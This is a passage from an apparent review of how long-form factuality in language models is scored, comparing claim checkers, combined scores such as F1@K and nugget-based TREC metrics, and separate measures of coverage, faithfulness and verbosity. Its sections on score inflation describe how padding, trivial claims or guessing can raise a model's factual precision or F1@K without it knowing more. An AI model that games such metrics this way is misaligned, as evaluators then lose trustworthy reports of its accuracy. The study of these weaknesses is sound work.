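Most of the gap is more likely to come from the checking procedure than from the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model and probably knows less about obscure people, but all six models that Jafari and colleagues tested scored between 6.3% and 14.1% on biographies, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at 14.0%.

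The largest difference is probably in the evidence. BAFE searches again for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Jafari and colleagues retrieved documents once per question and judged all the claims in the answer against them. They extracted an average of 11.4 reference facts per person from these documents, while GPT-4o-mini made about 2.5 times as many claims, roughly 28 per biography. If each fact could confirm only one claim, no more than 40% of the claims could pass, however accurate the biography was. This calculation is rough because the extraction may have missed facts in the documents.

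The coverage results also suggest a poor match between the evidence and the answers. GPT-4o-mini's biographies covered only 9.1% of the reference facts, or about one per person. A biography would normally share more than one fact with an encyclopedia article on the same person, so the retrieved passages may often have been about something else. The instructions for extracting facts may also have lowered coverage by favoring new or unusual facts over general statements.

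Labeling may account for some of the rest. Jafari and colleagues used VeriScore's extraction method, which can keep a date or place attached to a claim, while BAFE follows FActScore in splitting text into atomic facts. For example, if the evidence confirms where someone was born but not when, "She was born in Lyon in 1931" fails as one claim but scores one out of two when split. Neither study ran the other's checker on its own answers, so exactly how much each difference contributed is unknown.

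In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) test the effect of the evidence more cleanly by changing it while keeping the answers the same. They asked GPT-5 and two smaller models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They scored the answers with a version of FActScore, first using each subject's own Wikipedia page and then adding pages from a Wikipedia search. For the least-viewed subjects, they also added pages that link to the subject's page.

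Some claims passed only when the checker had the additional pages. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall and never reached hurricane strength. The checker judged that the storm's own page supported neither claim. It found support for the rainfall claim in the search results and for the strength claim in the linked pages.

| GPT-5's answers in English | Own page only | With search results | With linked pages |
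|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed disasters | 0.88 | 0.76 | not tested |
| Least-viewed disasters | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Least-viewed rivers | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Least-viewed cars | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

More evidence lowered most of these scores, even though adding a page can't make an earlier page stop supporting a claim. This is probably because the checker passes only the five highest-ranked paragraphs to the judge, so less relevant text can push out the paragraph that supports the claim. The effect was stronger in Chinese, where adding search results cut GPT-5's precision on disasters from 0.40 to 0.18. All of these changes are much smaller than the gap of more than 75 points between the two biography studies.

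*FactAlign* (2024) reports that changing the source of evidence made little difference. It replaced SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia retriever, and the two versions' counts had correlations of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. A high correlation means that the versions rank answers similarly, but one could still give consistently lower scores. A Wikipedia-based checker might therefore be good enough for comparing two models, but its scores would not be comparable with those from a Google-based checker.

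The judge can also differ, even between scores with the same name. The original FActScore used InstructGPT to extract claims, but that model is no longer available, so Braslavski and colleagues replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) removes both differences by running four checkers with GPT-5.4 as the only language model and giving each checker the source document as well as the web pages it retrieves. The remaining differences between the checkers' scores come mainly from how they split and judge claims.

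### Unsupported claims that may be true

Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against Google Search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Only 6% of the claims in this combined group were contradicted.

Some inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one that mentioned a 2019 systematic review without identifying it. Others made a connection that no single source stated. For example, GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Song and colleagues searched extensively and found no evidence for or against this. The statement may be fabricated, or it may be true but obscure, and the label "unsupported" covers both cases.

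The proportions also depend on the subject. Jafari and colleagues found the highest contradiction rates in biographies, probably because birth years and similar details are easy to contradict. Claims about broad historical or economic developments are harder to settle. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge, which a checker would have to infer from many documents. A model that writes about such developments can therefore have lower factual precision than one that lists dates, even if it doesn't make up more claims.

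### Raising precision without knowing more

A model can raise its factual precision by saying little. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims alongside the score. In their results, for example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar factual precision on biographies, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per answer, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and refused less often.

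A long answer can also score well without being informative. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write biographies full of either trivial facts or repetitions of easy ones. GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 82.2% on FActScore, compared with 54.0% for Mistral-7B's ordinary ones.

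Core, their defense, filters the claims before the checker judges them. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

The obvious facts are statements that hold for almost any subject of the same kind, such as "this person exists". A claim with a probability of 0.98 given those facts has a weight of 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. Core then keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", so Core can keep only one of them, and the more specific claim has more weight. Core also drops claims that the obvious facts already imply, and limits the share of claims that don't follow from the answer's text.

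| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

With the Core filter, every trivial or repetitive set scores below the ordinary biographies. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues inserted false claims into biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the clean originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

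The filter lowered scores for ordinary answers only slightly on biographies, but on medical questions it lowered Mistral-7B's SAFE score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Either those answers contained a lot of padding or the filter removed useful true claims, and the scores alone can't show which. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to several ways of extracting claims and found that FActScore changed by less than two percent for all but one, where it dropped by almost four. Padding may thus be a minor problem in text from models that haven't been trained to exploit the score. It becomes more serious when developers train models for factual precision, as some already do.

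Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core won't prevent every way of inflating a score, and that it depends on the models that judge whether one claim implies another. Core also doesn't address answers that say too little. Some scores penalize answers with few claims, but Jiang and colleagues note that more claims don't always mean better coverage. Measuring omissions requires a separate coverage score or a combined one such as F1@K.

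### Checkers from 2025 and 2026

Several newer checkers try to make the procedure more efficient or reduce the errors from splitting answers into claims. VeriFastScore and FaStFact, both from 2025, streamline the steps to save time. FaStFact also scores each claim from 0 to 1 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits each claim into a core fact and qualifiers, such as a date or a condition, and scores each part separately so that one wrong detail doesn't fail the whole claim. For example, suppose a text says that France is in Europe and that its population in 2026, excluding the overseas departments, is 64.5 million. VeriScore extracts two claims, so if the year were wrong, the score would be 1/2. TriQua counts two core facts and two qualifiers, so the same error gives 3/4. It counts repeated parts only once, so simple repetition doesn't raise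 the score.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human labels for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies, using five language models as judges. TriQua had the lowest average error with all five, but the differences were small. With the largest Qwen model as judge, its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, an earlier method that splits text into subject, relation and object. RefChecker's scores sometimes correlated better with the human ones than TriQua's did. An average error of eight points is too large for comparing two individual answers, though it matters less when averaging over many.

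*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, judges a simple sentence as a whole, and examines individual connections only if the map has long chains or separate parts. If the evidence leaves a connection unsettled, it writes a new claim about that part and searches again. The paper reports the best average results across five language models on a score that also accounts for how much of the text a checker covers. However, the checker gives one verdict per sentence and rejects the sentence if any connection is false. The example about *City of God* would score 0 out of 1 instead of 2 out of 3, so these scores are not comparable with factual precision.

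FactReasoner (2025) allows for sources that disagree. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and uses it to correct answers. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true. Supporting passages raise that probability and contradicting passages lower it, with more weight given to reliable sources. FactReasoner labels a claim true above 0.5, false below 0.5 and unverified at exactly 0.5, which separates contradicted claims from those without evidence.

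FactCorrector gives a language model the false and unverified claims, with evidence on the false ones, and prompts it to rewrite the answer. In one example, factual precision rose from 0.42 to 0.93 after the model revised the false claims and removed an unverified one. Deleting unverified claims raises precision even when those claims are true, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also measure how comprehensive the corrected answers are.

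## Combining accuracy, coverage and length in one score

Deleting doubtful claims from an answer raises its factual precision but may lower its coverage. Researchers have to weigh one against the other when they rank models, and usually when they train them, since most training methods need either one reward per answer or a judgment of which of two answers is better. A combined score uses a formula to weigh them. It is meant to stop a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing, or by saying so much that some of it is bound to be right.

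*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a training method that rewards answers for claims that the model makes consistently and penalizes them for claims that it makes inconsistently. Without the penalty, training favored longer answers, and the model made about as many claims as one trained to prefer the longest answer. A model trained to prefer the shortest answer made very few claims and had poor factual precision.

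### Nuggets and a character allowance

Combined scores are older than large language models. In the early 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran question-answering competitions, or "tracks", at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Some questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?", had no single correct answer, so the organizers needed a way to give partial credit.

Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), describes the pilot study. Human assessors listed the facts that a definition could contain, later known as nuggets, and marked the ones it had to contain as vital. The share of vital nuggets in an answer gives its recall. Recall alone would not do, because a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect score. Precision requires a count of all the facts in an answer, and assessors found this unworkable. It is unclear,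 for example, how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Voorhees therefore used length as a crude substitute:

- recall R = vital nuggets matched ÷ all vital nuggets
- allowance = 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget matched (vital or not)
- precision P = 1 if the answer is within the allowance, and otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length
- score = (β² + 1) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

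The parameter β sets how much more recall matters than precision. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees reports that β was arbitrarily set to 5 in the pilot and was 3 in the 2004 competition.

This example applies the formula to the invented answers A and B, assuming that all ten reference facts are vital nuggets and that the answers' lengths of 360 and 1,200 characters exclude spaces. A matches five nuggets, so its recall is 0.5. Its length is within its allowance of 500 characters, so its precision is 1. With β at 3, it scores 0.53. B matches eight nuggets, so its recall is 0.8. It exceeds its allowance of 800 characters by 400, which lowers its precision to 0.67, and it scores 0.78. If recall and precision count equally (β = 1), B still scores higher, but by less, with 0.73 against 0.67. At a β of 0.5, A scores higher, with 0.83 against 0.69.

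The pilot's rankings also depended on β. System G gave some of the shortest answers of the eight systems, averaging 165 characters, and ranked fourth at a β of 5. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, G rose to first place, ahead of the more verbose F, which had been first.

For a fixed β, the scores were fairly reliable. Two assessors judged every question independently, and the resulting rankings differed only in the order of two systems with very similar scores. Both rankings put F first and A second, as did the assessors' overall ratings of quality. However, an analysis of the 2003 competition found that with 50 questions, two systems' scores had to differ by at least 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few pairs differed by that much.

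The formula ignores whether text that matches no nugget is true. One system's answer about the actor Christopher Reeve consisted of five fragments. Three matched a nugget, which gave an allowance of 300 characters. The whole answer was only about 170 characters long, so the other two fragments, one of which was "the name attraction", did not lower the score. Similarly, A could add 140 characters of invented material without lowering its score.

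### F1@K

Automatic claim checkers made it practical to count the claims in an answer, which the TREC assessors couldn't do. F1@K, which Song and colleagues adopted from the SAFE checker, uses that count instead of length. If an answer makes N claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

- precision P = S ÷ N
- recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

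where K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. An answer gains nothing from supported claims beyond K unless they also raise its precision. VeriScore, as a score for a model, is the average F1@K of its answers.

TREC's formula and F1@K penalize different faults, as two changes to B show.

| Version of B | TREC score (β = 3) | F1@K (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.89 |
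| Four fabrications replaced by equally long true claims that aren't among the ten facts | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 1,200 characters of pleasantries added | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The TREC score stays the same if the fabrications are removed, and padding has no effect on F1@K. Recall in F1@K counts supported claims up to K, not how many of the required facts are covered. B makes 16 supported claims, so it has full recall at a K of 10 even though it leaves out two of the ten facts that the question calls for.

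The choice of K can decide which answer wins:

| K | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

K also determines when guessing raises the score. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K), and adding a claim raises the score on average if its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. At a K of 10, A scores 0.67, so adding any claim with a better than one-in-three chance of being supported would raise its score on average. Adding one true claim and one fabricated claim would raise it to 2 × 6 ÷ 17, or 0.71. Training a model on F1@K can therefore reward it for including claims that are more likely false than true, at least until the answer has K supported claims.

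Refusals, on the other hand, score badly. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to be more accurate, using VeriScore as the main measure. Training models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong reduced the average score over five sets of questions from 65.6 to 30.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 24.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Plain factual precision would not have penalized the models for abstaining, because it leaves refusals out of the average. But F1@K arguably penalizes refusals too heavily. It gives them 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is fabricated, so a model that cannot answer correctly loses nothing by making something up.

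In the same study, using VeriScore as a training reward raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 6.4 points and that of Qwen3-14B by 1.7, but slightly lowered the scores of two smaller Qwen models. Luo and colleagues' proposed method did better, with Qwen3-8B reaching 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B reaching 71.8. It trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. VeriScore also provided the training labels, so some of the improvement may reflect what it tends to accept.

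### Where K comes from

Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of question, as the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models tested. This avoids having to decide how much a good answer should contain, but it makes each model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. If most of them write answers as short as A, K will be about 5 and A will score higher than B, but if most make ten claims or more, B will score higher. Scores from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same K, and a new generation of wordier models would raise K for every model.

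Papers also define K differently. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the median number of claims, as Song and colleagues do, while Luo and colleagues describe K as the expected number of correct claims. If a typical answer makes 20 claims, 12 of them supported, K is 20 by the first definition, which gives B a score of 0.80, and 12 by the second, which gives B a score of 0.89.

Using a single K for a whole type of question causes another problem, because some questions need three facts and others need thirty. With K at 10, a complete three-fact answer gets a recall of 0.3. To reach 1, the model would have to add seven more true statements, even if the question doesn't need them.

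### FActScore's penalty for short answers

FActScore also has a length target, though a much less demanding one. Min and colleagues define the score as factual precision alone, but by default their released software lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims, or roughly two sentences. Without this penalty, as *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, an answer with a single correct claim would outscore a long answer with one error in a hundred claims.

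A makes only five claims, so it would lose part of its perfect score, while B would keep its 0.8. The threshold applies to all claims, not just supported ones, so A would avoid the penalty if it included five more claims that were fabricated, although its precision would fall to 0.5.

According to the documentation by Min and colleagues, the penalty usually doesn't change how systems rank unless some of them always give very short answers. Their results suggest this is because the 12 models listed averaged between 17 and 61 claims per biography, and the penalty has no effect above 10. It therefore can't distinguish a model that gives 17 claims from one that gives 61. The penalty matters more in experiments that ask for one- or two-sentence answers, where it could make them look less accurate than they are. The software reports the score with and without the penalty, and users can turn it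 off, so a paper on short answers should state which version it used.

### Reference facts instead of a target count

Jafari and colleagues object to setting K from model output. They argue that the number of facts a good answer should contain depends on the question, the level of detail requested and what the person needs to know, and that model behavior is not a reliable guide to this number. They instead extract reference facts from retrieved documents, merge near-duplicates and use the resulting list.

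The importance of a fact depends on its ratings from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (s):

α × (r − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (s − 1) ÷ 4

where α and β, which has nothing to do with TREC's β, set the weight of each rating. With both at 1, a fact rated 5 and 5 has an importance of 2, one rated 3 and 3 has an importance of 1, and one rated 1 and 1 has none and drops out of the weighted score. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

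The table below gives their unweighted results for six models. Each cell lists the figures for biographies, LongFact and LongForm (a collection of more varied writing prompts), in that order. The reference lists averaged 11.4 facts for biographies, 7.4 for LongFact and 10.2 for LongForm.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Claims per reference fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% / 35.9% / 22.7% | 5.0% / 30.3% / 5.3% | 3.2 / 4.1 / 1.8 |
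| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0% / 34.4% / 27.7% | 9.9% / 31.8% / 8.5% | 3.3 / 4.7 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% / 36.5% / 20.1% | 3.0% / 34.7% / 4.4% | 2.8 / 5.3 / 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% / 35.5% / 20.7% | 4.8% / 37.9% / 6.2% | 2.5 / 4.6 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% / 38.6% / 33.4% | 9.1% / 42.6% / 7.2% | 2.5 / 5.2 / 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% / 28.6% / 24.5% | 10.9% / 44.4% / 8.3% | 3.1 / 8.1 / 3.1 |

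On LongFact, the combined F1 score penalizes making too many claims. Gemini had the highest recall but made 8.1 claims for every reference fact, and its F1 of 30.4% put it fourth of the six models. GPT-4o-mini came first with 36.8%. (The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini an F1 of 44.4%, but in its tables that figure is Gemini's recall.) On biographies, Gemini was first in precision, recall and F1. On LongForm, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest F1, at 8.9%.

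Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. This holds for all six models on biographies and LongForm, but Mistral, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had higher recall than precision on LongFact. A reference list built from the wrong passages distorts recall as much as precision, and such lists probably explain the low figures for biographies. Replacing K with retrieved facts therefore removes the dependence on other models but adds a dependence on the search.

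Some of the F1 scores are lower than both the precision and the recall they combine. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has an F1 of 28.2% on LongFact, but combining its average precision and recall would give 32.9%. This is probably because the researchers calculated F1 for each answer and then averaged the scores. An answer with high precision that covers none of the reference facts gets an F1 of 0, however much it adds to the average precision.

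The paper doesn't report F1@K for these answers, but its averages allow a rough estimate for LongFact. The median model made about 37 claims per answer. Using that number as the target count K, instead of comparing answers with reference facts, would keep GPT-4o-mini in first place but move Gemini up from fourth to third and Mistral down from second to fourth.

Models covered the few facts rated most important more reliably than the full list, so a score that weights all facts equally understates how useful the models are to a reader who only needs the essentials.

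### Charging more for a contradiction than for an omission

GAMUT, a more recent benchmark, also starts from the facts a complete answer should contain, but it penalizes getting a fact wrong more than leaving it out. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A question might ask what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each question has a list of about 15 checks, which a language model drafted from web sources and people revised.

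Some checks require a minimum number of items from an open-ended list, such as at least two of seven dishes that use an ingredient. This minimum serves the same purpose as K, but it is set for each question and doesn't depend on how much other models write.

A language model judges whether the answer meets each check (M), partially meets it (P), misses it (S) or contradicts it (C). With the number of checks in each group, the score is

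(M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

which ranges from −1 to 1. GAMUT calculates this separately for critical, valuable and background content, then averages the three results with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If the ten reference facts are ten equally important checks, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.8, as long as B's fabrications don't contradict any of the ten. If two of them contradict the two facts that B failed to mention, B's score drops to (8 − 4) ÷ (8 + 4), or 0.33, which is below A's. With a penalty of 1 per contradiction instead of 2, B would score 0.6 and stay ahead. The penalty therefore matters as much as K or TREC's β, and it reflects a judgment about how much worse a false statement is than a missing one.

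Among the 14 models tested, a more cautious model sometimes scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 met 45.3% of the checks and contradicted 2.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1% and contradicted 5.9%. Claude's overall score was higher, 53.1 to 51.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, probably because the scoring penalizes contradictions and gives extra weight to critical content. When the questions named their subject, so that models didn't have to identify it from a photograph, Gemini led 66.2 to 59.9.

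Omissions were far more common than contradictions for every model. The top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%, for a score of 58.7. An invented statement only counts if it contradicts one of the checks, so these figures don't show that fabrication is rare. Neither B's other two fabrications nor any amount of padding would lower its score.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the 14 models identically when each graded all the answers, and neither favored its own. However, Chen and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft the questions and checks. Human revision may have removed most of the resulting bias. But if the checks still lean toward facts that Gemini tends to find or rate as important, Gemini's answers would cover more of those facts whichever model graded them.

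## Reporting each quality separately

A combined score fixes how much a false statement matters compared with a missing one, but users may weigh the two differently. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts medical and legal work, which requires cautious and highly factual answers, with brainstorming and tutoring, where people often prefer richer content despite some risk of error. Reporting separate figures for accuracy, coverage, length and fabrication instead lets readers choose their own weights.

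Answers with opposite faults can also get the same combined score. Suppose a third answer, C, makes 20 claims. Ten are supported and cover all ten facts the question calls for, and the model made up the other ten.

| Answer | Factual precision | Factual coverage | F1 | Missing facts | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 10 |

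A and C tie, although A leaves out half of what the reader needs and half of C is invented. F1@K with K = 10 also gives both 0.67. Anyone who saw only these scores would not know whether to ask the model for more detail or more caution.

### Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness

For summaries, a widely used profile comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, a different team from the one behind VeriScore. A language model carries out two tasks. It checks each sentence of the summary against the source document and labels it with one of seven types of factual error, "other error" or "no error". It also goes through a list of key facts, which are short sentences that each carry one important piece of information, and decides whether the summary conveys each fact and in which sentences. The results give three measures:

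- faithfulness = summary sentences without a factual error ÷ all summary sentences
- completeness = key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts
- conciseness = summary sentences that convey at least one key fact ÷ all summary sentences

In the paper's example, a summary has three sentences and the list has four key facts. One sentence is free of errors, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary conveys three of the key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two sentences convey at least one key fact, so conciseness is 67%. At least one of those two sentences must contain an error, but it still counts toward completeness. A high completeness score therefore doesn't guarantee that the summary gets the key facts right. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which uses completeness and conciseness to steer summaries, notes that neither assesses faithfulness.

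Counting sentences is also coarser than counting claims, so a sentence with one key fact and three irrelevant details still counts as concise. In the example, joining the irrelevant sentence to one of the others with "and" would raise conciseness from 67% to 100% without removing a word.

Song and colleagues tested FineSurE's faithfulness measure on 2,246 news summaries that people had already annotated for errors. With GPT-4 as the judge, its balanced accuracy on single sentences (the average of its accuracy on sentences with errors and its accuracy on those without) was 86.4%. Its scores for whole summaries had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.32 for ROUGE-1. Two earlier methods that give only one score per summary did about as well (0.84), so FineSurE's main advantage is that it also shows which sentences are wrong.

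*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tested FineSurE's three measures against human scores in six domains and two languages. Correlations ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9 for completeness, 0.5 to 0.8 for conciseness and 0.4 to 0.85 for faithfulness, so FineSurE can be much more reliable on one quality than on another, even for the same summaries. The three measures are still used, for instance in *DUALVIEW* (2026), where a language model must predict all three for a given summary.

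Completeness depends heavily on where the key facts come from. FineSurE uses human-written lists of key facts when they exist, and otherwise has a language model extract them. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, applied FineSurE to GPT-4o's 200-word summaries of telephone conversations that lasted about ten minutes. Completeness was 100% in all four languages they tested, which they call unrealistic because a summary that short must leave something out. However, they had extracted the key facts from the summaries they were scoring, so the result reflects this setup more than the formula. Their own coverage score, which uses facts from the conversation, ranged from 28% to 50% for the same summaries.

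Sung and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize error-filled automatic transcripts and translations of the conversations. When checked against the correct text, more than 91% of the facts in the summaries were still accurate in every language, but coverage fell from 28% to 17% in Arabic and from 40% to 28% in Spanish. The summaries had become vaguer. For example, one opening that had listed health, family and home renovations instead mentioned personal and family updates, which was still true but less informative. A reader who saw only the faithfulness score could have concluded that the transcription errors did little harm.

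The two measures also ranked models differently. Of four models that summarized the correct text, GPT-4o was the most faithful, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coverage and the lowest faithfulness. When a conversation mentioned the classes a child was taking at summer school, GPT-4o reduced them to "various sports". DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep such details but more often added ones nobody had mentioned. Sung and colleagues suggest choosing a model according to whether the task needs detail or an accurate overview. They checked the measures against human judgment only on a small scale, with 12 people ranking 132 pairs of summaries. Coverage had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the rankings for informativeness, while faithfulness had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the rankings for accuracy.

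### Characters beyond a sufficient answer

YapBench (Borisov et al.) measures verbosity more finely than FineSurE's conciseness metric because it counts every character beyond a baseline, the minimal sufficient answer. The researchers produced the baselines by trimming drafts, and where several short answers were correct, they chose the most common one. The 304 prompts fall into three categories.

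| Category | Prompts | Example | Baseline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear input | 60 | A row of smileys | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Factual question | 126 | Who wrote *1984*? | "George Orwell" |
| One-line code | 118 | Count the lines in a file | `wc -l file.txt` |

A model's score in each category is its median excess, and its overall score is the average of the three medians. Among 76 models available at the end of 2025, the overall score ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be more verbose, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). Turning on a model's reasoning mode had no consistent effect: it barely changed the score of Claude Opus 4.5, from 97 to 99, but roughly halved that of DeepSeek-V3.2, from 426 to 215.

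Models with almost the same overall score were verbose in different situations:

| Model | Unclear input | Factual questions | One-line code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |

Grok 4.1 Fast kept its replies to unclear messages short but added a lot to its answers to simple factual questions. When someone asked for the smallest planet, it went on to discuss Pluto's status. GPT-5 added very little to factual answers but a lot to its replies to unclear messages. For a service that answers factual questions, the overall scores would hide a roughly thirtyfold difference between the two models.

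The verbosity score ignores accuracy, so a model that answered "Sydney" when Borisov and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia would have no excess length. This matters little with such easy prompts, but on harder questions a verbosity score would need an accuracy score beside it.

A short answer can still be hard to read. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a user who found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. This is one person's impression, without full prompts or outputs. The review recommends scoring readability, relevance and faithfulness independently and reporting length and coverage as well. It also notes that few comparable measurements of the newest models exist.

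### Fewer facts, and much less coverage

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies how models combine news articles with different political leanings. Each of its 1,907 questions comes with one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning article. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from each article alone, and the researchers split these answers into facts. An automatic system labeled a fact as biased if it appeared in only one of the three answers and its selection or emphasis could sway a reader. A fact labeled as biased can still be entirely true. Coverage is the share of the remaining facts that a model includes when it answers from the three articles together.

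On a subset of 500 questions, they compared older and newer models of similar size.

| Change from older to newer model | Words per answer | Facts per answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen3-8B | −9% | −11% | −30% (0.540 to 0.378) |
| Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B | −49% | −49% | −20% (0.447 to 0.359) |

Neither length nor the number of facts would have predicted these changes in coverage. The newer Qwen model included nearly as many facts as the older one, but far fewer of them matched the reference list. The newer Llama model included about half as many facts as the older one, but its coverage was only a fifth lower.

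Lai and colleagues suggest that the newer Qwen model paraphrases and generalizes more instead of staying close to the articles' wording. Paraphrasing alone shouldn't lower coverage, because their matching system is supposed to accept paraphrases, although it may miss some. Generalizing could lower it, since a vague statement doesn't convey a specific fact. The model may also have picked other facts from the articles, or made some up. Lai and colleagues don't check whether the articles support the facts in an answer, so they can't separate these explanations. Adding factual precision to the profile would help to do so.

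Reporting separate figures can also expose inconsistent results. One method of training Qwen2-7B to be less biased reduced the share of biased facts in its answers from 10% to 2.4%, while coverage fell from 0.540 to 0.206. Lai and colleagues conclude that the model became less biased mostly by saying less. However, the share of the articles' biased facts that it repeated rose slightly for all three political leanings. If a model repeats at least as many biased facts and they make up a much smaller share of its answers, the answers should contain more facts, not fewer. Some part of the measurement therefore probably needs rechecking, which the bias score alone would not have shown.

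### Short messages that gain unsupported content

In the study by Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), *From Generation to Collaboration*, four models edited doctors' written replies to make them more empathetic. The 163 replies went to prostate cancer patients who had had surgery. The study extracts the medical facts from the original and from the edited reply, ignores expressions of sympathy, and compares the two lists in both directions:

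- fact recall = original facts that the edited reply still conveys ÷ all original facts
- fact precision = facts in the edited reply that the original supports ÷ all facts in the edited reply

Precision here measures faithfulness to the doctor's reply, so even sound medical advice lowers it if the model added it.

| Model | Original facts preserved (of 934) | Facts in edited replies | Unsupported facts in edited replies |
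|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 (91.5%) | 1,194 | 113 (9.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 743 (79.6%) | 1,230 | 260 (21.1%) |
| Mistral-7B | 732 (78.4%) | 1,373 | 320 (23.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 744 (79.7%) | 1,429 | 355 (24.8%) |

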